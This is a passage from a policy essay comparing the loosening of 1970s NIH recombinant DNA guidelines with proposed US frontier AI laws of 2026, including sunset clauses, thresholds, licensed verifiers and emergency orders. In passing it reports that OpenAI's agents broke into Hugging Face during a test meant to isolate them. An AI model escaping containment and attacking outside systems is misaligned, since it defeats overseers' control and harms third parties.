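Opponents of the research slowed the revision. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued in May 1977 to stop all recombinant DNA research. In another lawsuit, opponents tried to block an American experiment designed to measure the risk, but a court rejected their request in March 1978. Fredrickson later complained that the strict rules had made it harder to find out how dangerous the research was.

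In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, some with heavy penalties. Scientists campaigned against them, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Cambridge, Massachusetts, considered its own rules, treating the research as a matter of local public health (*Asilomar Goes Underground*). The bills gave scientists a strong reason to accept the NIH guidelines, since Congress might have imposed something worse, but they also made officials more cautious about loosening the guidelines. Joseph Califano, the health secretary, had his staff examine the revision closely, and they added another public hearing.

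The new version exempted many experiments and lowered the required containment for others. It also suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. It required the NIH to publish each proposed change at least 30 days before the advisory committee discussed it in public. The NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months.

### From strict rules to light ones

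Later changes came quickly. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, lists them.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many K-12 experiments, and many scientists needed to notify only their local safety committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for work with other host organisms |
| July 1981 | Research with K-12 and a few other hosts exempted |
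| April 1982 | Simpler guidelines, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding, with prior review for certain experiments |

About 80% of the research used K-12, so the July 1981 exemption freed most of it from the guidelines. Johnson attributes the loosening to years of experience, which had persuaded many people that the early estimates of risk were exaggerated. The polyoma results also helped, and by February 1980 EMBO's advisers were citing them in calling for "a radical simplification" of the rules. But laboratories also pushed for change, and the exemption was a response to a letter from representatives of the local safety committees.

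In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for the moratorium, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary and abolishing all penalties. The committee's working group refused to make them voluntary. Its chair, Susan Gottesman, offered an alternative that kept them compulsory for institutions that received NIH money, and the committee approved it by 17 votes to 3 in February 1982. The new guidelines were much looser than the 1976 version, but the NIH could still punish institutions that ignored them.

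### Who wrote the rules

Critics objected that scientists had written the rules for their own work and then loosened them. The committee's membership in July 1976 supports the first claim. Thirteen of its 14 members were scientists or doctors, and the other was a professor of public affairs. One of the scientists, David Hogness, had been putting fruit-fly DNA into bacteria. The specialists invited to Ascot included researchers who wanted to do the experiments they were judging, and the organisers did not officially invite Britain's advisory group, which had public members.

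The critics also thought the scientists had asked too narrow a question. Asilomar's participants discussed whether an experiment might make people ill, but paid little attention to who would own the technology or how its use might change society. Yi reports that one participant later regretted ignoring the effect of big business on universities.

The government answered part of this criticism in December 1978, when Califano added 14 members to the committee, six of them from outside biology. Berg and other scientists protested, fearing that laypeople would not understand the science (National Library of Medicine). Ray Thornton, a former congressman, later became chair. The committee met in public and the NIH published its records, so outsiders could see what the scientists were arguing for. But by then the evidence for the first big loosening had come from the scientists' own meetings.

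The best reply to the critics is that the harms they feared did not appear. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, calls the introduction of the technology "ultimately innocuous". He served three terms on the committee, so he is not an independent judge. The absence of harm before 1979 could also mean that the strict rules worked. The years after July 1981 are a better test because most of the research was exempt by then, and the feared epidemics still did not occur.

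Walters estimates that the rules delayed the research by two or three years at most. If he is right, starting too strictly did real but modest harm.

### Why the strategy worked, and whether it would work for AI

Public funding gave the NIH much of its control. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorisation to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA. The NIH restricted his grants for the next three years. The NIH had less power over companies, which the guidelines did not bind, but most chose to comply. Genentech and Eli Lilly sent the committee their plans for large-scale production.

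Frontier AI developers depend on investors and customers instead of research grants, so a government cannot control them by withholding research money. It would need other powers, such as the EU's ability to keep a model off its market. Without such powers, asking the companies to start with strict rules would be a request for another moratorium.

The small number of researchers also made oversight easier. The leading scientists fitted into one conference centre, many already knew one another, and the NIH could learn from grant applications who was doing what. Frontier AI is at least as easy to oversee in this respect, because so few companies build the most capable models, but publishing a model's weights removes much of that advantage.

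The Asilomar statement noted that nobody had yet put genetic engineering to practical use, so a delay deprived scientists of publications and patents more than sales. Even so, commercial pressure tested the guidelines early. Boyer, who co-invented the technique, co-founded Genentech in 1976, and Yi describes a breach of the rules at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene. AI companies already sell frontier models to millions of people, so strict initial rules would be much more expensive for them and their customers. The companies would also have more reason to push for looser rules before the evidence arrived.

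The K-12 strain also stayed the same from 1976 to 1981, so five years of safe work with it was good evidence that the next experiment would be safe. A new AI model, by contrast, may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, so a regulator could reasonably relax its restrictions on a model with a good record but would need fresh evidence before relaxing them for the next one.

Biologists could also weaken their bacteria and check how many survived outside the laboratory. AI developers have no equally reliable measure of containment, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to isolate them.

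As biologists learned more about K-12, they became less worried, and each major revision loosened the guidelines. By contrast, much of what governments learned about frontier AI in 2026, from Mythos to the Hugging Face attack, suggested that existing controls were too weak. A regulator following the Asilomar principle would have tightened them.

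## Legal designs that let rules change without being abandoned

The National Institutes of Health could revise its genetic engineering guidelines without asking Congress because they were conditions attached to grants. A rule that binds private AI companies usually needs a statute. Legislators who expect to make mistakes therefore have to include a way to correct them in the statute.

Two members of the US House of Representatives tried this in 2026. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a federal law overriding state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts joined him, and wrote that Anthropic's Mythos announcement had motivated her. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, appeared on 4 June. On 23 July they introduced its frontier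 AI provisions, much altered, as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act*.

| Subject | Draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Life of the companies' duties | Three years | No expiry |
| Life of the ban on state laws | Three years | No expiry |
| State laws blocked | Those that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
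| Federal office in charge | CAISI, written into law | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Money | $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, plus fees | Fees to cover the cost of registering developers |
| Licensed private verifiers | Six-monthly audits of developers with revenue above $500 million | Reports at least every six months on developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
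| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None | Orders that lapse after 45 or 90 days |

Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* reports that the co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Bullock thought the draft was the best federal plan so far for overseeing frontier AI, but that the harm from its ban on state laws would outweigh the benefits of the rest. The FRONTIER Act narrowed that ban and made it permanent.

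### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause addresses Thierer's complaint about forgotten rules, because the law expires on a set date unless its supporters make the case for it again. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, gives this reason for letting the draft's ban on state laws expire, saying that it would force Congress to "remain engaged". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) report that the companies' duties would also have expired after three years.

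A good law with an expiry date can end because the legislature does nothing. The Department of Homeland Security used to inspect high-risk chemical plants to check their defences against terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. The department's authority expired that month, although nobody had shown that the plants no longer needed inspecting. A 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks also reached its expiry date, in September 2025, and the June draft would have extended it to 2035.

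Sunset clauses work better when the industry would also lose if the law lapsed. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees that fund much of its work on new medicines. Congress has to renew the fees every five years and has always done so, because companies want quick reviews and the agency needs the reviewers they pay for. In return, the companies help negotiate the terms of each renewal.

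The June draft had some of this balance. If Congress had let it expire, developers would have escaped the federal audits, but the states could probably have enforced their own laws again. If only the duties had expired, while the states remained barred from enforcing their laws, developers could have escaped both sets of rules by delaying a vote. The draft's three-year term was very short, however. It left room for at most six rounds of six-monthly audits, or three if officials spent the first 18 months writing rules and licensing auditors, so Congress would have had little evidence for deciding whether to renew it.

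The FRONTIER Act drops both dates, which protects the companies' duties from neglect. But if federal officials enforced those duties weakly, the states could not step in until Congress voted to let them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the ban targets.

The ban would also take effect before the federal rules were in place. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the states would lose their powers at once, but the federal channel for incident reports would not be due until late August, and developers' safety frameworks and first audits not until March 2028. If officials licensed the first verifier in late August 2027, the largest developers could wait until August 2028 to hire one. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute,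 which supports the bill, asked for state laws to remain until the federal rules are ready.

Trahan now seems to agree that the ban goes too far. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she was rewriting the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. A federal minimum solves the problem better than an expiry date would, because states could pass stricter laws whenever the federal rule proved too lax. Her version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. The reported changes do not include an expiry date or money for CAISI.

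Trahan's Republican partner, Obernolte, had not signed on to the bill by 1 December. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but their 56 Senate seats leave them four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate, so Trahan may need Republican votes to pass the bill.

### Thresholds that officials can update

A review clause makes officials reconsider a rule but, unlike a sunset clause, doesn't end it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary must review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and, every two years, the thresholds that decide which companies the law covers. The under secretary could change these federal rules directly after taking public comments, whereas California's yearly review of SB 53 ends in a recommendation to legislators.

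The American bill lets the under secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The European Commission can move its computing threshold up or down, subject to a veto. The under secretary must take account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", yet more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, because a model can become dangerous with less computing power. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects any given ability to become about ten times cheaper within a year, so a fixed threshold could soon miss dangerous models, as the EU's could.

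The one-way power would let officials quickly correct a threshold that is too strict, but only Congress could correct one that is too lax, which is the more important error to fix quickly. The power's limits do assure small developers that no official will extend the law to them without a vote in Congress, and this promise probably made the bill easier for Republicans to support.

Ball, who wants to regulate companies instead of individual models, adds that developers now update models almost weekly. Like Leicht, he objects that older thresholds missed the "reasoning" models, whose gains came from later training. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses these objections by counting later training towards the threshold of 10^26 operations and basing its stricter duties on a company's size.

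But its size test has a gap. A company counts as large only if it has both spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years. A laboratory that had spent several billion dollars but sold almost nothing would not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor, though it would still have to report incidents. The June draft had the same problem because it relied on revenue alone.

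### Triggers tied to tested capabilities

Computing power and revenue are only indirect signs of how dangerous a model is. A capability trigger applies a rule when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, so the rule need not be rewritten whenever training methods change. Companies already use such triggers voluntarily. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter security because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Shortly before the release, it had narrowed its security standard to exclude some attacks by insiders. A company can make such changes when it sets both the trigger and the security requirements that follow.

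Governments have less practice with triggers. The secret benchmark in the June executive order addresses Leicht's worry about developers gaming a test, but a secret test can still mismeasure a model. Suppose a law applied to any model that completed at least 20 of 40 hacking tasks. A model with a true success rate of 55% would score below 20 about one time in five by chance. If its developer could run the test three times and submit the lowest score, the model would escape the law about half the time. Officials can reduce this error by using more tasks, running the tests themselves, or setting the trigger well below the level they fear.

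The FRONTIER Act relies on each very large developer's licensed verifier, rather than a fixed score, to notice when a model has become more dangerous. If new information or an emerging ability invalidates an earlier finding of safety, the verifier has seven days to tell the developer and the under secretary. The developer then has seven days to say what it will do, and the verifier has seven more to judge whether that is enough. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. A verifier's judgement would be harder to game than a published score, as long as the verifier is willing to use it.

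The standard the verifier must apply is worrying. Under the bill, a model's risks are acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh them, allowing for the probability and size of each. A model that brings $2 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage would pass, because the expected damage is only $1 billion. The developer and its customers would get most of the benefits, while the damage could fall on anyone. A limit on the probability of a disaster, regardless of the benefits, would be clearer and harder to dispute.

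### Reasons for a change of course

American law already makes agencies explain themselves when they change a rule. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts before it took effect, arguing that carmakers would fit belts that drivers could detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs a reasoned explanation to repeal a rule, just as it does to make one. The Court found the agency's explanation inadequate, partly because it had not considered requiring airbags alone.

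In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court set out what the explanation must contain. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated a single swear word in a live broadcast, then decided to treat even one as indecent. The Court accepted the change by five votes to four. An agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but it need not prove that the new policy is better. It must explain the change in more detail if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

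Later cases show that agencies can still change their policies if they explain the change and consider how far people relied on the old ones. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Labor Department because it had reversed a decades-old position on overtime pay at car dealers with almost no explanation. In 2020 the Court stopped the first Trump administration from ending protection for immigrants who had arrived as children, because officials had not considered how far those people relied on it. In 2025 the Court ruled unanimously for the FDA against makers of flavoured e-cigarettes, who said the agency had changed its requirements unfairly.

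This doctrine would make it difficult to quietly roll back the FRONTIER Act's rules. An under secretary who raised the computing threshold tenfold would need to give reasons consistent with the evidence on file. But a court can take years to decide, and it won't reject a policy merely because a better one exists.

The doctrine also does not apply to much of what American officials did about AI in 2025 and 2026. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the law on agency procedure does not cover the president, so Trump needed no evidence to revoke the reporting duty Biden had imposed. Courts rarely review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule, and not enforcing a rule is one of the easiest ways to abandon it.

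The FRONTIER Act's strongest requirement for reasons concerns emergency orders. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The process has several steps:

- The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem unless there is no time. It lapses after 45 days at most.
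- The developer can ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- A final order needs a written finding. It lapses after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding on the facts at that time.
- Every order must state what would end it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets those conditions.

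Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days. The secretary would have to publish final orders and the reasons for lifting any order, with sensitive parts removed.

These are small, well-placed sunset clauses. Officials can't easily renew an order through neglect, and a mistaken order expires on its own. The procedure also answers most of the complaints about the Fable directive, since Anthropic would have had a hearing and the public would at least have learned why the government lifted the restriction. The bill would forbid officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a model on these grounds. Officials could still cite a different ground, such as ordinary export policy, and a court would have to decide whether that was their real reason.

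But the bill requires the secretary to give reasons only for acting. If a verifier refers a dangerous model and the secretary does nothing, nobody has to explain why. The FAA made a similar mistake after the Lion Air crash.

### Private regulators with a public licence

Much of the FRONTIER Act depends on independent verification organisations, private auditors licensed by the government. The idea draws on *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), in which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, argued that governments should set the results they want and let private regulators work out how to achieve them. They developed this proposal in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023).

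Under their plan, a government might set a maximum accident rate for some use of AI. It would license private regulators that could show their methods met the target. Every company covered would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose among them and switch. The regulators would compete to invent cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw licences from those that failed.

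This could be quick because a private regulator can replace an outdated test without waiting for an agency to issue a new rule. Trahan's office likewise calls private verifiers "inherently more agile" than a federal regulator. But the plan works best when the government can count failures, as it can with accident rates for driverless cars, and it cannot do this for a catastrophe that has not happened.

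Ball's version is voluntary. A developer could choose to meet the standards of a private body authorised by the government, and in exchange it would not be liable for harm done by customers who misused its models. Several bodies would compete, and the government could withdraw a body's authorisation. Ball hopes that the legal protection would attract developers. Its main drawback is that someone injured by misuse of a participating developer's model would have a harder time getting compensation.

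California legislators proposed two bills along these lines in 2025. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general approve private standard-setting bodies, and developers certified by those bodies could have used the certification as a defence in injury lawsuits. The nonprofit Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, backed it. AB 1405, a narrower bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. Registration helps the public identify bad auditors, but being registered doesn't show that an auditor is good.

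Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three state frontier laws that makes audits compulsory, according to DLA Piper, which adds that Virginia's law on verifiers imposes no requirements. An Illinois audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the auditor must be competent. Bullock considers the provisions well designed but expects them to fail because developers choose and pay the auditors, the law gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules, and generally accepted standards for auditing frontier AI barely exist. He predicts a "race to the bottom" in which auditors compete to cause their clients the least trouble.

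Credit-rating agencies show how this can happen. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Since the 1970s, the companies that issue bonds have paid for the ratings. From 1975, American financial rules gave special weight to the ratings of recognised agencies, so issuers needed them. Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that issuers could shop among Moody's and its rivals for better ratings, and that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

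The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country, so payment by clients was not the only cause. Competition did not correct the error. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that corporate bond ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well as a third agency, Fitch, took business from the two leaders. This is a problem for Ball's proposal and for Hadfield and Clark's, which both rely on competition to improve private regulators.

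In 2010 the Senate voted for a public board that would assign credit rating agencies to some bonds, so that issuers could not pick the most generous agency. Congress settled for a study, and the board was never created. Congress did make the agencies easier to sue over ratings quoted in bond documents. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote their ratings, and within days the Securities and Exchange Commission waived its requirement that some documents include them.

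The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would make a licensed verifier immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct proved by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might accept work that could bankrupt them. The bill therefore relies mainly on the licence to keep verifiers honest. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if it loses its independence, if its methods become obsolete, or if models it assessed prove unacceptably risky and it had not warned about them.

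An example with invented numbers shows how strong this threat has to be. A verifier has three clients, each paying $20 million a year. A harsh report gives it a 30% chance of losing the client, an expected loss of $6 million. If it gives an undeserved good report and officials find out and revoke its licence, it loses all $60 million. Leniency therefore carries the larger expected loss only if the chance of discovery is above 10%. Since catastrophes are rare, officials can't wait for one to expose a bad report. The bill would let the under secretary order a fresh assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings, but this power needs expert staff who would use it often. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the verifiers' independence every year.

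The licence could also make verifiers too strict. Since a warning protects them if something goes wrong, they may recommend every fix they can think of, which could make the important ones easy to miss. The bill does not clearly require a developer to make the fixes, which was also Bullock's objection to the June draft. The bill does require the developer to reply within 14 days and the verifier to say whether the reply is adequate. A public summary and the prospect of an emergency order would add pressure, but a developer could disagree with its verifier for a long time without breaking the law.

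These verifiers would be more independent than the Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf, but the bill would still let developers choose their verifiers. A public board that assigned verifiers, like the one the Senate wanted for bond ratings, would remove the verifiers' main reason to be lenient.

### Evaluators with money but no power to stop

Someone in government also has to understand what the verifiers report. Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the best-known public body of this kind. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. It is part of the technology ministry, has a budget of about £66 million a year and employs more than 100 technical staff, many of them from leading AI companies and universities. It tests models, often before release, and publishes research on what they can do.

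The institute has no legal right to see a model and no power to delay one. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not given it the pre-release access the British government believed they had promised. Access improved later, but it still depends on companies' goodwill, and a company the institute embarrassed might withhold its next model. The government said in July 2024 that it would put legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

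There are good reasons to keep examiners separate from enforcers. Companies may speak more freely to scientists who cannot fine them, and scientists may prefer research to prosecution. The National Transportation Safety Board has worked this way for decades, with no power to ground an aircraft. But the Transportation Department must answer each of the board's recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal. Britain has no frontier AI regulator that could receive such a recommendation from the institute. The FRONTIER Act does not require the commerce secretary to respond when a verifier refers a model, although a similar rule with a much shorter deadline would be easy to add.

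Money is the other weakness in the American plans. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft describes a CAISI with several times its present budget and freedom to pay experts above the usual government scale. But the draft would only have authorised the money. Congress would still have had to provide it in its yearly spending bills, and could have given less. The FRONTIER Act authorises no money beyond the registration fees and doesn't mention CAISI, so a president could close that office while the Act remained in force. The new under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, with no guaranteed budget for staff.

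The FDA's experience suggests that fees are a more dependable source of funding than yearly spending bills, and they would not need to give the companies paying them influence over the rules. Bank supervisors in New York already charge the companies they oversee. A fee set by statute and paid into a fund that the evaluator controls would be much harder to cut quietly than a line in the budget.

### The president's power to dismiss

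Secure funding does not protect an agency's leaders from dismissal. For most of the twentieth century, Congress let the president dismiss some regulators only for good cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this limit for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without claiming such a cause, and she sued.

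She lost by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officials who use that power must answer to the president, who must be able to remove them. The commission issues binding rules, decides cases and sues in federal court, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that it "unquestionably exercises executive power" (also quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). The Court overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

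The ruling directly covers only the Federal Trade Commission, but dozens of agencies have similar protections, and the Congressional Research Service thinks those protections are now precarious. On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection because of the central bank's distinct history. The three dissenting justices asked why only monetary policy deserved this exception. The majority also left open whether a president can directly dismiss lower officials appointed by the head of a department.

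The ruling would almost certainly cover an AI commission with power to license, fine or stop developers. The FRONTIER Act doesn't create one. The commerce secretary appoints the under secretary and makes the final decision on emergency orders, and the president can dismiss the secretary at any time. Bullock noted in July that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. A body that only tested models and published the results might use too little executive power to be covered, but the Court did not define the limits of that power.

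State officials offer some protection because a president cannot dismiss them. The FRONTIER Act lets state attorneys general request the reports and sue developers that break the rules. Trahan's office said of the June draft that shared enforcement would prevent the federal government from being "a single point of failure". But while a suit by the US attorney general against a developer is pending, no state can sue the developer over the same violation, and any state suit already under way is suspended. A president who wanted to protect a company could therefore have the attorney general file a weak case against it.

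Congress can still control how agencies act, even if it can't protect their leaders. According to the Congressional Research Service, it could require the Senate to confirm more officials, set a minimum number of commissioners for any decision, or demand votes from both parties. It could also require procedures such as public comment before a rule changes. These measures make it harder for one person to drop a rule, but they can also slow an agency or stop it from acting. A commission without enough members could neither restrain a dangerous model nor lift a mistaken restriction. The delay would do much less damage if Congress applied such requirements only to decisions that permanently loosen a rule, since the FRONTIER Act already makes companies wait 180 days for a higher threshold to take effect.
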